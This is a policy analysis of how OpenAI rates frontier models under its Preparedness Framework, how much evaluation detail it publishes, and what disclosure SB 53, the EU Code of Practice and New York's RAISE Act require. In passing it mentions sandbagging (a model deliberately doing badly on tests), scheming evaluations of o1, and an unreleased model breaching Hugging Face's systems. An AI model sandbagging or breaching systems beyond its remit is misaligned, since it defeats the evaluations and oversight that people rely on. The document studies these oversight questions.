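# How much evaluation detail OpenAI publishes behind its preparedness ratings

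## How does OpenAI decide that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards?

OpenAI publishes a safety document, called a system card, when it releases a major AI model. Much of the card covers everyday safety, such as how the model responds to users in distress and how easily a cleverly worded prompt gets around its refusals. In the preparedness section, OpenAI rates how far the model could help cause severe harm, reports the tests behind the rating and describes its safeguards. This section comes tenth in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), after long chapters on the model's behavior and on how well OpenAI can monitor it. It is near the front of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out in November.

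OpenAI bases the ratings on a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which it first issued in December 2023 and replaced with a second version in April 2025. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Astra card, published about two weeks later, OpenAI still applied version 2's conditions for cybersecurity almost word for word.

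### The categories and their thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability under the Framework only if it can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm and can measure progress along that path. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories.

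Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must already have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
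| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with lab equipment attached, carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |
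| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Automates AI research fully: either it is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI bases its "biological and chemical" rating mainly on biology tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

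The measures a rating requires also depend on the category and level. A High rating in biology requires security controls (protection of the model itself against theft and tampering) and safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity requires both and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. For a Critical rating in any of the three categories, the Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none in April 2025 and expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical. It was still working on the update in mid-August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity.

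All of these thresholds are defined by what a model might enable in the world, not by test scores. Nobody can measure that directly, for example by giving a model to a hundred novices and counting how many produce a pathogen. OpenAI therefore tests for proxies, which causes most of the difficulty in checking a rating.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. It runs them on every frontier model it plans to release, on internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and on existing models when the conditions of use change a lot (for example, if it publishes a model's weights). For each test, OpenAI chooses a score beforehand, called an indicative threshold. If a model reaches that score, OpenAI considers that it may have reached the capability threshold.

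For example, one of Astra's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, about laboratory know-how that people normally learn only by doing the work. The indicative threshold is 80%, the score from choosing the most common expert answer to each question. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, but it declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

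That correction is part of elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do. Someone trying to build a weapon would not give up at the first refusal, so a test that stops there measures the model's willingness to answer rather than its ability. Under the Framework, OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined adversary could extract. It uses the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps). For Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes on the tests for High biology, which overstates the model's ability if it would have got some of those answers wrong. On tests for Critical biology, it also ran a "helpful-only" version, a variant without the usual refusals, so it could observe the answers directly.

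OpenAI's staff then compile the results, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this internal document as the former "Preparedness Scorecard" under a new name. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold. If the SAG finds the evidence too thin for either conclusion, it can ask for what the Framework calls a deep dive, which may involve human experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, trials in a wet lab, or assessments by outside organizations. Because this work is slow and expensive, it comes after the automated tests and only where the SAG sees a need.

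OpenAI can also act before the evidence is complete, as it did with Astra's cybersecurity rating. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm determination on September 1, based on benchmarks and on exercises in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and operating system under expert supervision. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development, though it had continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It released Astra two days later. In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High only as a precaution, and notes in the card that further wet-lab studies might change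 that conclusion.

Once a model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. Against malicious users, for example, they might argue that the model refuses even under sustained attack, that monitors would catch an abuser in time, or that only vetted customers have access. The SAG considers this report together with the capability rating and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

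The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; in the Framework's words, the SAG has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's board checks leadership through its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and reverse decisions. Outside experts take part only when OpenAI invites them.

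OpenAI publishes very little of the paperwork. Its employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The public gets the system card, and OpenAI's promise of disclosure allows it to redact and summarize what it publishes. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the safeguards section as "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report".

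### Why the scores do not settle the rating

Test scores inform OpenAI's rating of a model, but they aren't enough to work out the rating, even with the indicative thresholds. Version 2 of the Framework makes the determination a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If no test crosses its indicative threshold, the SAG may conclude that the model is below High, but it doesn't have to. If some do cross, the SAG may still decide that the tests were poor and the model lacks the capability. Three of Astra's four tests for High biology came out above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High. The Framework has no rule on whether two would have been enough.

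It makes sense to leave room for judgment, because tests go out of date, vary in quality, and may miss things that an expert learns from watching a model work for a week. A mechanical rule would also be easy to game. But a reader who has every published score still can't reconstruct the rating unless OpenAI explains how it weighed them. The GPT-6.2 card partly addresses this by putting the tests that OpenAI used to assess a threshold under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments", which shows readers which scores counted but not how much weight each one had.

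OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of a model after its release. This is surely right. A score at or above the indicative threshold therefore establishes that the model can reach it, but a score below the threshold doesn't establish that the model can't, unless somebody also puts an upper limit on how much higher the model could score with the best possible elicitation.

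The tests are much better at showing that a dangerous capability is present than at showing that it is absent. On one test for Critical biology, which involves predicting how well variants of a viral shell will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. Whether that margin is wide enough depends on how much more a skilled team could get out of the same model with better tools and a few months of work. OpenAI commits in the Framework to accounting for this uncertainty, but doesn't specify how large an allowance it makes. An outsider who reran the test and got 0.61 would not have shown that OpenAI made an error, because the original score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

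Version 2 also contains very little about the tests themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, points this out and refers readers to the system cards instead. It also objects that the passages on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". That conclusion is a little harsh, since the Framework does bind OpenAI to a procedure. But because the procedure ends in a judgment, readers must rely almost entirely on the published evidence to assess OpenAI's decisions.

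### Three questions a reader might check

"Can anyone check the rating?" runs together questions that call for different evidence.

To check the scores, a reader needs to know whether the model performed as OpenAI reports and whether the test measured what it was meant to measure. That requires the test questions or a good description of them, the grading method, the settings and tools, and ideally access to the same version of the model. A score can be too low because the testers failed to elicit the model's full ability, or too high because the model saw the answers in training, as OpenAI suspects happened on a cybersecurity benchmark where Astra scored 100%.

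Even accurate scores don't by themselves show that OpenAI's determination is justified. A reader would also need to know why OpenAI chose each indicative threshold, what other evidence the SAG saw, and how it dealt with conflicting results. For a rule-out, where OpenAI concludes that a model is below a threshold, the reader also needs an argument that better elicitation would not have brought the model up to that threshold.

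Whether the safeguards suffice depends on how often attacks get through, how quickly monitors react and how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept. Capability scores have almost no bearing on this.

The risk that OpenAI has rated a model too low depends on the rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Critical is the top of the scale, so OpenAI cannot have rated the models too low in cybersecurity, and public safety depends on the safeguards. If OpenAI has wrongly ruled out a Critical rating in biology, the models lack protections that its policy requires, and evidence that the High safeguards work as designed would not reveal the mistake.

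## What has OpenAI promised, and what does the law require it, to publish?

OpenAI publishes evidence for its ratings partly because it has promised to and partly because California law has required some of it since January 2026. Neither the promise nor the law requires OpenAI to publish enough for an outsider to check a rating. European regulators have a right to a much fuller account, but they must keep it confidential.

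### What the 2023 beta promised

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to keep a Scorecard, a frequently updated record of the risk level in each category before and after safeguards. In the main text, OpenAI did not expressly promise to publish the Scorecard or the test results behind it. The framework's rule on visibility applied within the company. The board and staff would be able to see reports and decisions, with redactions where OpenAI kept research compartmentalized.

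OpenAI was already publishing system cards by then, and the beta lists them among the company's existing safety processes. The beta also presents the whole policy as one way of meeting voluntary commitments, brokered by the White House, that OpenAI made in July 2023. Companies agreed to report publicly on each significant new model. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as companies could responsibly disclose them.

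The beta did promise that qualified, independent third parties would audit the Scorecard evaluations to make sure OpenAI reported results accurately, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold audits, so a handful might have met the commitment. Still, an auditor who can rerun a test on the real model is better placed to catch a wrong score than any reader of a system card.

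Version 2 replaces it with a weaker provision. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In the same revision, OpenAI added an explicit promise to publish.

### What section 5.2 covers

OpenAI's promise is one paragraph in section 5.2 of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The company commits to releasing information about its Preparedness results for "major deployments" to raise public awareness of what frontier AI can do. That is a modest aim, because people can know that a model scored 63% on a biology test without being able to check whether the score is right.

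The Framework doesn't define "major deployments", and its rules on testing and safeguards also cover some models that OpenAI never releases. Section 5.2 doesn't clearly require OpenAI to tell the public about a Critical model that it doesn't release. OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra nearly four weeks before release, but no clause appears to have required it to.

For deployments that do count, OpenAI's first promise is to publish "the scope of testing performed". A list of the tests would probably satisfy this. OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise to publish the test questions, grading methods, tools or number of attempts, all of which affect what a score means.

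OpenAI then promises "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category". The word "each" means OpenAI can't leave out a category because the results are awkward. Otherwise the phrase is very loose. A full table of scores with error bars would fit it, and so might a paragraph on what the tests generally found. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the indicative thresholds, and without them a reader can't tell whether a score is reassuring.

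The clause also leaves out the Research Categories, a second list of capabilities for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. One of these is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, for example by deliberately doing badly. If a model might be sandbagging, a low score in biology is much weaker evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities there. For the Research Categories, OpenAI promises only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

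The third item, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", is potentially the most valuable, but strictly it covers the decision to release the model, not the rating. This makes little difference when OpenAI rates a model below High, because the rating is the main reason the model can be released without extra safeguards. For a model rated High, though, OpenAI could explain the release by describing the safeguards and write very little about why the model isn't Critical.

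OpenAI adds that it will publish any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". Evidence against deployment that did not change the decision was presumably not decisive, so the promise does not seem to cover a dissent within the Safety Advisory Group or a worrying result that the group set aside as unreliable. A reader who wanted to check the decision would want to see such evidence.

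For models "beyond a High threshold", OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards it has put in place. Its internal Safeguards Report is meant to include evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and notes on the report's own limitations, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these.

Finally, OpenAI allows itself to publish results and safeguards in a form "redacted or summarized where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Both reasons are legitimate in principle. A detailed account of a biology test, for example, might help somebody build a weapon. But "such as" makes them examples, so OpenAI can withhold material on other grounds too. It doesn't promise to mark what it has removed, to explain why, or to show the full version to anyone outside the company. The permission to summarize probably matters more than the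 permission to redact, because readers can see a blacked-out line but can't tell from a summary how much was left out.

OpenAI sets a stricter disclosure standard elsewhere in the same document. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it acknowledges this publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's. It must also "share information to validate this claim". The same standard in section 5.2 would require OpenAI to publish evidence for each rating.

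### Findings or reports?

Some press coverage in April 2025 gave the impression that OpenAI had promised much more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company would begin publishing Safeguards Reports besides its Capabilities Reports, and would release both with each new model.

OpenAI didn't promise to publish its two internal reports. In its announcement, it said it would continue to publish its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier release, as it had for six earlier launches, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. For those launches, it published system cards. The public-disclosure clause in section 5.2 mentions neither internal report. The announcement describes them in a separate passage, which a journalist could easily conflate with the promise to publish findings.

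So the public has a claim to some information about the results, but OpenAI chooses what to release. The Framework also commits OpenAI to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning. If OpenAI follows this policy, it has a written record of how the group weighed the evidence for each rating, but section 5.2 doesn't require it to release any of that record.

OpenAI has made a similarly qualified statement about the work of outside testers. It appears in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to an international questionnaire about how AI companies manage risk, which it filed on the day it published version 2. OpenAI says it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and it decides which findings are relevant. Its examples are two independent evaluators' tests of o1. Apollo tested for scheming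 (covertly pursuing a goal of the model's own), and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research.

### The revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced changes to the Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. It wanted the new version to connect its safeguards across training and deployment and to suit more capable models, but gave no date for its release. OpenAI also wrote that it intended to involve outside organizations and to "share more of what we learn", without mentioning the disclosure clause.

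The explicit promise to publish results, in the document OpenAI is revising, dates from 2025. Axios and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) both described the document as mostly dating from 2023, which is fair for parts of it, such as the role of the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Framework by early December 2026, so as far as outsiders can tell, section 5.2 still stands as written in April 2025. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 announcement as its source for the Framework. The ratings in the GPT-6.2 card of November 17, quoted in full in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), still use version 2's three categories and its High and Critical levels. The next day, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls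 from training to deployment. It includes a part on disclosing incidents, which is separate from disclosing the evidence behind a rating.

### What the law adds

A company can choose not to keep a promise in its own policy, but three sets of rules now cover some of what OpenAI has promised.

| | When it applies | What the public gets | Who else gets information | Rules on leaving things out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
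| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Since April 2025, voluntarily | Information on testing, reasoning and safeguards | Nobody outside OpenAI by right | OpenAI may redact or summarize "where necessary" |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | A state office gets summaries about models in internal use | Five permitted grounds; the developer must explain redactions and keep the original text for five years |
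| EU Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | A summarized report, so far as it helps to assess or reduce risk | The EU's AI Office gets the full report | The company may remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From January 1, 2027 | Broadly as in California | A new state office oversees developers | Broadly as in California |

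OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with the Californian and European rules. When releasing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The two documents overlap heavily in biology and cybersecurity, where the new one's top two risk tiers repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. They differ on AI self-improvement, which the new document includes under "loss of control", with tiers of its own. The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But unlike the Preparedness Framework, it applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training.

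#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They may put all of this in a system card.

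The law requires only summaries, so a developer can comply without publishing individual scores, thresholds, test questions, or the reasoning that led from the scores to a rating. OpenAI's own promise goes somewhat further on reasoning, since it covers the reasoning for the release.

SB 53 is much stricter than section 5.2 about redactions. A developer may redact only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Nobody outside the company sees that information automatically, but the company would still have it if the state attorney general investigated.

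These rules apply when a developer redacts a document that it publishes to comply with the law. If the law requires only a summary, a developer that writes a short one has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to justify. California's rule may therefore do little about details left out of a summary, the kind of omission that is hardest for a reader to notice.

The ban on misleading statements is probably more useful to readers. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety framework, which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders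 still can't check the scores in a system card, but OpenAI would take a legal risk by publishing invented scores.

The ban gives section 5.2 only limited support, because OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its safety framework under SB 53. If OpenAI published less than section 5.2 promises, it would break that promise, but it wouldn't obviously break the law unless what it published misled people about the risk or how OpenAI manages it.

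SB 53 also partly covers models that a company does not release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps these summaries out of its public records.

#### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring the evidence a reader would need, but companies send that evidence to the regulator. Companies sign the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for following it.

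By the time it puts a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code's safety and security chapter must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. It must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe its evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

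With that material, an official could do much of the work of checking a rating. The samples would help show whether a test measured what it was meant to, and whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. A stated safety margin would help the official judge narrow misses, such as Astra's on the viral-shell test.

The public has no right to see the full European Model Report. Companies need only publish a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. OpenAI treats the Model Report and the Californian transparency report as one document under two names, but the Model Report is a full account for a regulator, while the Californian report can be a set of summaries for the public.

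OpenAI has also said that every six months it will decide whether the Model Reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception could matter a good deal, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November.

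#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has not yet affected any OpenAI system card. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its publication requirements for large developers largely follow those in California's law, and it adds an oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

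The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Developers would not have had to publish the records. The amendments replaced most of the bill's text with wording close to California's, which has no such record-keeping requirement.

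## What did the scorecard tell readers, and what replaced it?

Before any of these laws applied, OpenAI's system cards included a scorecard that rated a model at one of four levels in each of four risk categories. The scorecard appeared until early 2025. Version 2 of the Framework then cut the four levels to two, and since then OpenAI has reported only whether a model has reached High or Critical. The change removed a rough but useful measure of how fast the models were approaching High, though it also separated what a model can do more clearly from how well OpenAI's safeguards contain it.

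### Four categories, four levels and two ratings

In the beta Framework, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It defined Low, Medium, High and Critical levels separately for each category.

In CBRN, a Low model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gives experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because these people already have a lot of expertise. A model reaches High if it gives that kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, if anyone at all could use it to make a known threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat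 by itself when connected to lab equipment.

The other categories have similar scales. In cybersecurity, a Medium model makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. In persuasion, a Medium model writes about as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and a High model rivals a person who can change opinion across a whole country.

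OpenAI planned to rate every model twice in each category. The pre-mitigation rating would reflect the worst known case without safeguards, including versions of the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse. For the post-mitigation rating, OpenAI would run the same tests with safeguards in place. The pre-mitigation rating would determine how tightly OpenAI guarded the model against theft. OpenAI could release the model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was High or below.

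The post-mitigation rating combined a model's capability with its safeguards, which a reader would want to check separately. A model might be rated Medium because it wasn't very capable, or because it was very capable and OpenAI trusted its refusals, monitoring or access limits. In version 2, safeguards no longer lower the rating, and OpenAI has to argue separately that a High model's safeguards are good enough.

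In the beta, OpenAI justified grading risk below High by saying that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats" and fit its safeguards to them. It also called the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

### What OpenAI published for GPT-4o

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* on August 8, 2024, after releasing the text version of the model. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest in any category, so GPT-4o was Medium overall.

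The card has a box for each category, with a rating and one sentence of justification, followed by the test results. Each box gives one rating instead of the planned two, before and after mitigations, and the group's recommendation concerned the model before mitigations. The missing rating hardly matters for GPT-4o, because a model rated Medium without safeguards already met the condition for release. It matters more that the box that should cover all of CBRN is headed "Biological Threats" and the results under it are all about biology, so readers learned nothing about chemical, radiological or nuclear threats.

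OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills with 172 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model had ordinary hacking tools and ten attempts at each challenge. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI said the model often started with a sensible strategy but failed to change it when it didn't work. Readers can accept the Low rating without a numerical threshold, since a model that fails almost every professional challenge is unlikely to double a professional's speed.

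The biology results are harder to interpret. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about making a biological threat using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The design is good because it measures how much the model helps people, which is what the definitions of Medium and High are about. But OpenAI gave the pass rates only in a chart and did not state in the text how large an improvement would have counted as Medium.

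The card also reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, based on its most common answer from ten attempts. In April 2025, OpenAI published two human baselines for a test of the same kind: 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' consensus answers. If the two tests are the same, GPT-4o beat a strong individual expert and was still rated Low. That rating might be reasonable, since taking the most common of ten answers tends to raise a score and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a pathogen. But the card gave no human score for comparison, so readers in 2024 could not see that the rating needed explaining.

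Persuasion was the only borderline rating, and OpenAI gave the most detail about it. For text, it compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it was in three of twelve instances, which OpenAI judged "marginally" enough for a Medium rating. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human ones did, and its conversations 65% as much. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later, and OpenAI rated voice Low. It had registered its thresholds before the study, so it could not choose them to suit the results, but the card does not include the thresholds.

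In the model autonomy category, GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of tasks a model would need to do to copy itself or acquire resources, such as setting up another AI model on a rented server. It completed some of the steps. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff read them and found that the model had not actually done the task. GPT-4o resolved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and failed all ten attempts at machine-learning tasks from METR.

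### From one marginal Medium to four

In December 2024, OpenAI released a system card with o1, its first full model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI rated o1 Medium in CBRN and persuasion, and Low in cybersecurity and model autonomy. Under the beta's definitions, the CBRN rating meant that o1 could meaningfully help experts create known threats, but not people with only basic training.

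Later results add context to the Low ratings. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) includes o1 for comparison in tests on two simulated computer networks. o1 could not break into either network on its own or with hints, and it broke into the easier one only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. On PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce recent AI research papers from scratch, o1 scored 23%, one point below the better of the two newer models.

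Deep research, a tool that searches the internet and writes long reports, followed in February 2025. It ran on an early version of o3, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) has a scorecard with Medium in all four categories. In a little over six months, OpenAI's published ratings had gone from one marginal Medium to Medium in every category. Readers could see this change from the scorecards without understanding any of the tests.

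OpenAI warned in the deep research card that several biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, which would warrant a High rating. Deep research's CBRN rating was still Medium, the same as o1's. Medium covered everything from modest help for experts to the edge of real help for novices, so a model could move through most of that range without its rating changing.

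### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

In version 2, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they were "not operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. This explanation is correct but incomplete. Under the beta, OpenAI didn't have to change anything when a model moved from Low to Medium. The rules on security, release and development all applied only at High or above, and version 2 still has a High threshold.

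Stein-Perlman, an outside critic, had made much the same point in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a commentary that shares its title with the document it reviews. Stein-Perlman wrote that the beta's Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and called the High ones alarmingly high. Yet Stein-Perlman had earlier complained that OpenAI wasn't publishing the scorecard and the tests. The two views are compatible, because the public can still learn something from a level that changes nothing inside the company.

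OpenAI's explanation therefore shows why the company could make its decisions without Low and Medium, but not why readers no longer needed them. Readers arguably needed them more in April 2025 than before. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. If a model is considered safe because it can't do much harm, it matters a great deal how far below High it is and whether that distance is shrinking.

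With two levels, every model below High gets the same rating. In cybersecurity, o3 was rated below High, and GPT-4o would have been too. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional hacking challenges, while o3 solved 59%, as well as 89% of high-school and 68% of college-level challenges. The challenges and the number of attempts had changed since GPT-4o, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but those changes are very unlikely to explain such a large rise.

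Scores are far more precise than four labels, but readers can follow them over time only while the tests stay the same, and they often don't. In April 2025, OpenAI reported a virology test in which the model had to choose one answer, and the average human score was 40%. By August, the firm that wrote the questions had moved to a harder version with several correct answers, and the median expert scored 22.1%. OpenAI was right to adopt the harder test, but the new scores can't be directly compared with the old ones. A label such as Medium refers to what a model could do in the world, so its meaning can stay the same when the tests change.

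Even "High" doesn't mean exactly the same thing in both versions. In the beta, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new biological threat, even a weak one. In version 2, High covers only help for people with basic training, and helping an expert develop a new threat counts towards Critical if the threat is highly dangerous. A rating of "below High" in version 2 is therefore not quite the same as "Medium or Low" in the beta.

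Persuasion disappeared altogether. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, o1 and deep research Medium in that category, and version 2 doesn't track it.

### The first card without the lower levels

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, one day after publishing version 2. Instead of publishing a scorecard, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in all three Tracked Categories. It then gave a summary, a list of tests and the results for each category.

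Readers could roughly reconstruct the missing ratings by comparing the summaries with the beta, because the summaries still describe the old Medium level. OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts with the operational planning of a known biological threat, and that this risk was limited because such experts already know the field well. This matches the beta's definition of Medium in CBRN and its rationale. In the self-improvement summary, OpenAI noted that the models could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, which closely resembles one of the beta's conditions for Medium autonomy.

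OpenAI also repeated its warning from the deep research card and added that it expected its models to cross the High threshold in biology "in the near future". This is more useful than a Medium rating because readers learn that OpenAI expects capability to rise, and roughly how soon. The forecast was also right, since OpenAI treated a model as High in biology three months later. But the Framework doesn't require such a warning, and OpenAI gave no comparable estimate for the other two categories. In cybersecurity, it wrote only that the models were more capable than earlier ones and that it expected further progress on its tests.

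The o3 and o4-mini scores come with much better points of comparison than GPT-4o's did. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the 108 questions in ProtocolQA, a test about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini fell short of the consensus, and only a version of o3 that could browse the internet and had no refusal training beat the median. On the test of hands-on knowledge, no version reached the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all of them beat the 63% of a strong individual expert.

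OpenAI did not say which of these baselines, if any, marked the boundary of High. The models were above the human average on virology, between the two baselines on hands-on knowledge, and mostly below both on ProtocolQA. A fourth test, with long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat, was close to saturation, meaning the models scored almost too high for it to be useful in comparing them. OpenAI concluded that the models were below High. That may well have been correct, but OpenAI did not explain in the card how the group weighed the mixed results.

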